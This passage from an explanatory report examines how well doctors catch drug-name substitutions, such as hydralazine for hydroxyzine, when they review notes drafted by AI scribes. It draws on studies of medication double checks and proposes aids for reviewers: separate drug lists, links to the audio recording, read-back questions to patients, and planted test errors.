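
The wider evidence on double checks is thin. PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) summarises a review of 13 studies, only three of high quality, and reports fewer errors in one of those three. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) counts two of the three as favourable, and says that in one study double checks were better than single checks at detecting a wrong vial. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* replied to the review that hospitals should keep using such checks judiciously.

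The benefit of double-checking may also be small for the time it takes. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given after a double check and 2.98 after a single check. In the children's study, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average. Combining these results gives about 120 hours of checking per error prevented, but this only indicates the rough scale because the data come from different hospitals.

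A doctor reviewing an AI draft is making a primed check, since the scribe's answer is already on the screen. For the check to be independent, the doctor would have to enter the drug names before seeing the draft, and software would compare the two lists. This would use up some of the time the scribe saves, but a hospital could limit the extra work by requiring it only for new prescriptions and allergies.

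### Checking against the patient or against memory

A pharmacist who doubts an order can look at the patient's age, diagnoses and other medicines, and that information is still available the next day. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies in which a second check found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases. About half of those errors could have mattered to the patient. The pharmacist is also checking someone else's work, and people are worse at finding their own mistakes.

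A doctor signing a note has to check it mainly against memory of the conversation. At the end of a clinic, the doctor may confuse that conversation with those of perhaps 20 other patients, and reading "hydralazine" in the draft may change what the doctor remembers hearing. Even so, the doctor heard what the patient said, which a pharmacist can only infer.

This is the best argument for relying on the doctor's review, and some evidence supports it. The UC Davis doctors, who usually assessed a draft within hours of the visit, noticed that a scribe had reported the results of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, as those of an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan. The two names are four edits apart, a similarity of 0.76, which is higher than for hydroxyzine and hydralazine. Another doctor noticed "ovarian adenoma" in place of a different kind of ovarian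 tumour. These doctors were told to look for errors, but their reports show that a reviewer who was in the room can catch a substitution.

Doctors also do not always adopt what a model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when hospitals tried AI-drafted replies in practice, nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's help. Their notes were almost impossible to tell apart from those of specialists without it, which suggests that they did not copy from the chatbot. Neither result shows that doctors would notice one wrong word in an otherwise accurate draft.

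Review probably works best for a drug the doctor has just prescribed. A doctor who chose hydroxyzine knows why and may have discussed its side effects. Review is likely to work worst for the medicines and allergies a patient lists at the start of the visit, because the doctor hears each name once and makes no decision about most of them. Those lists are also the parts of a note that colleagues tend to reuse.

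### Aids for the reviewer

A scribe could list the drug names separately for the doctor to confirm before signing. Bala similarly advises doctors to check medicines and diagnoses first. Separating a name from its fluent sentence makes it less likely to seem right automatically, but may also remove a useful clue, such as "for itching" after hydralazine. The list should therefore include the reason for each drug and show the patient's previous medicines alongside. If hydralazine has replaced hydroxyzine since the last visit, the doctor can then see both names at once, and Tall Man lettering has helped with this kind of comparison. None of the studies of AI notes discussed here tested such a list, and it would not catch errors in terms other than drug names, such as "basilar ganglia".

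Linking each drug name to the recording would let the doctor hear the patient's own words instead of relying on a doubtful memory. The best evidence for this is indirect. The transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study worked from recordings, and most of the medication errors disappeared at that stage. But checking the text was their job, and a doctor would have to choose to click the link. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations already needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or 90 minutes a day for 20 patients. Playing five seconds of audio for each drug name would add about eight minutes a day if each patient mentioned five drugs. Software could save time by playing the audio only for names that other checks have flagged, but those checks would need to raise few false alarms.

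If the doctor reads drug names back to the patient, research on double checks suggests that the wording of the question matters. "You take hydralazine, is that right?" primes the patient to agree, while "What do you take for the itching?" makes the patient supply the name. Patients who don't know their medicines by name could show the box instead. Informed patients can also find subtle errors on their own. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a physician assistant who, as a patient, found wrong onset dates in her AI-written notes and new problems recorded as long-standing. This is only one case, and few patients could check a note as closely.

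Hospitals could also plant wrong names in drafts to measure how many their doctors catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The results would show whether doctors miss substitutions more often than blends, and regular tests might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. A hospital would need to combine results from many doctors, because a doctor who caught ten of 20 planted names could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The software would have to restore the right name as soon as the doctor tried to sign, and until then keep the draft away from patients, colleagues and any program that turns notes into orders.
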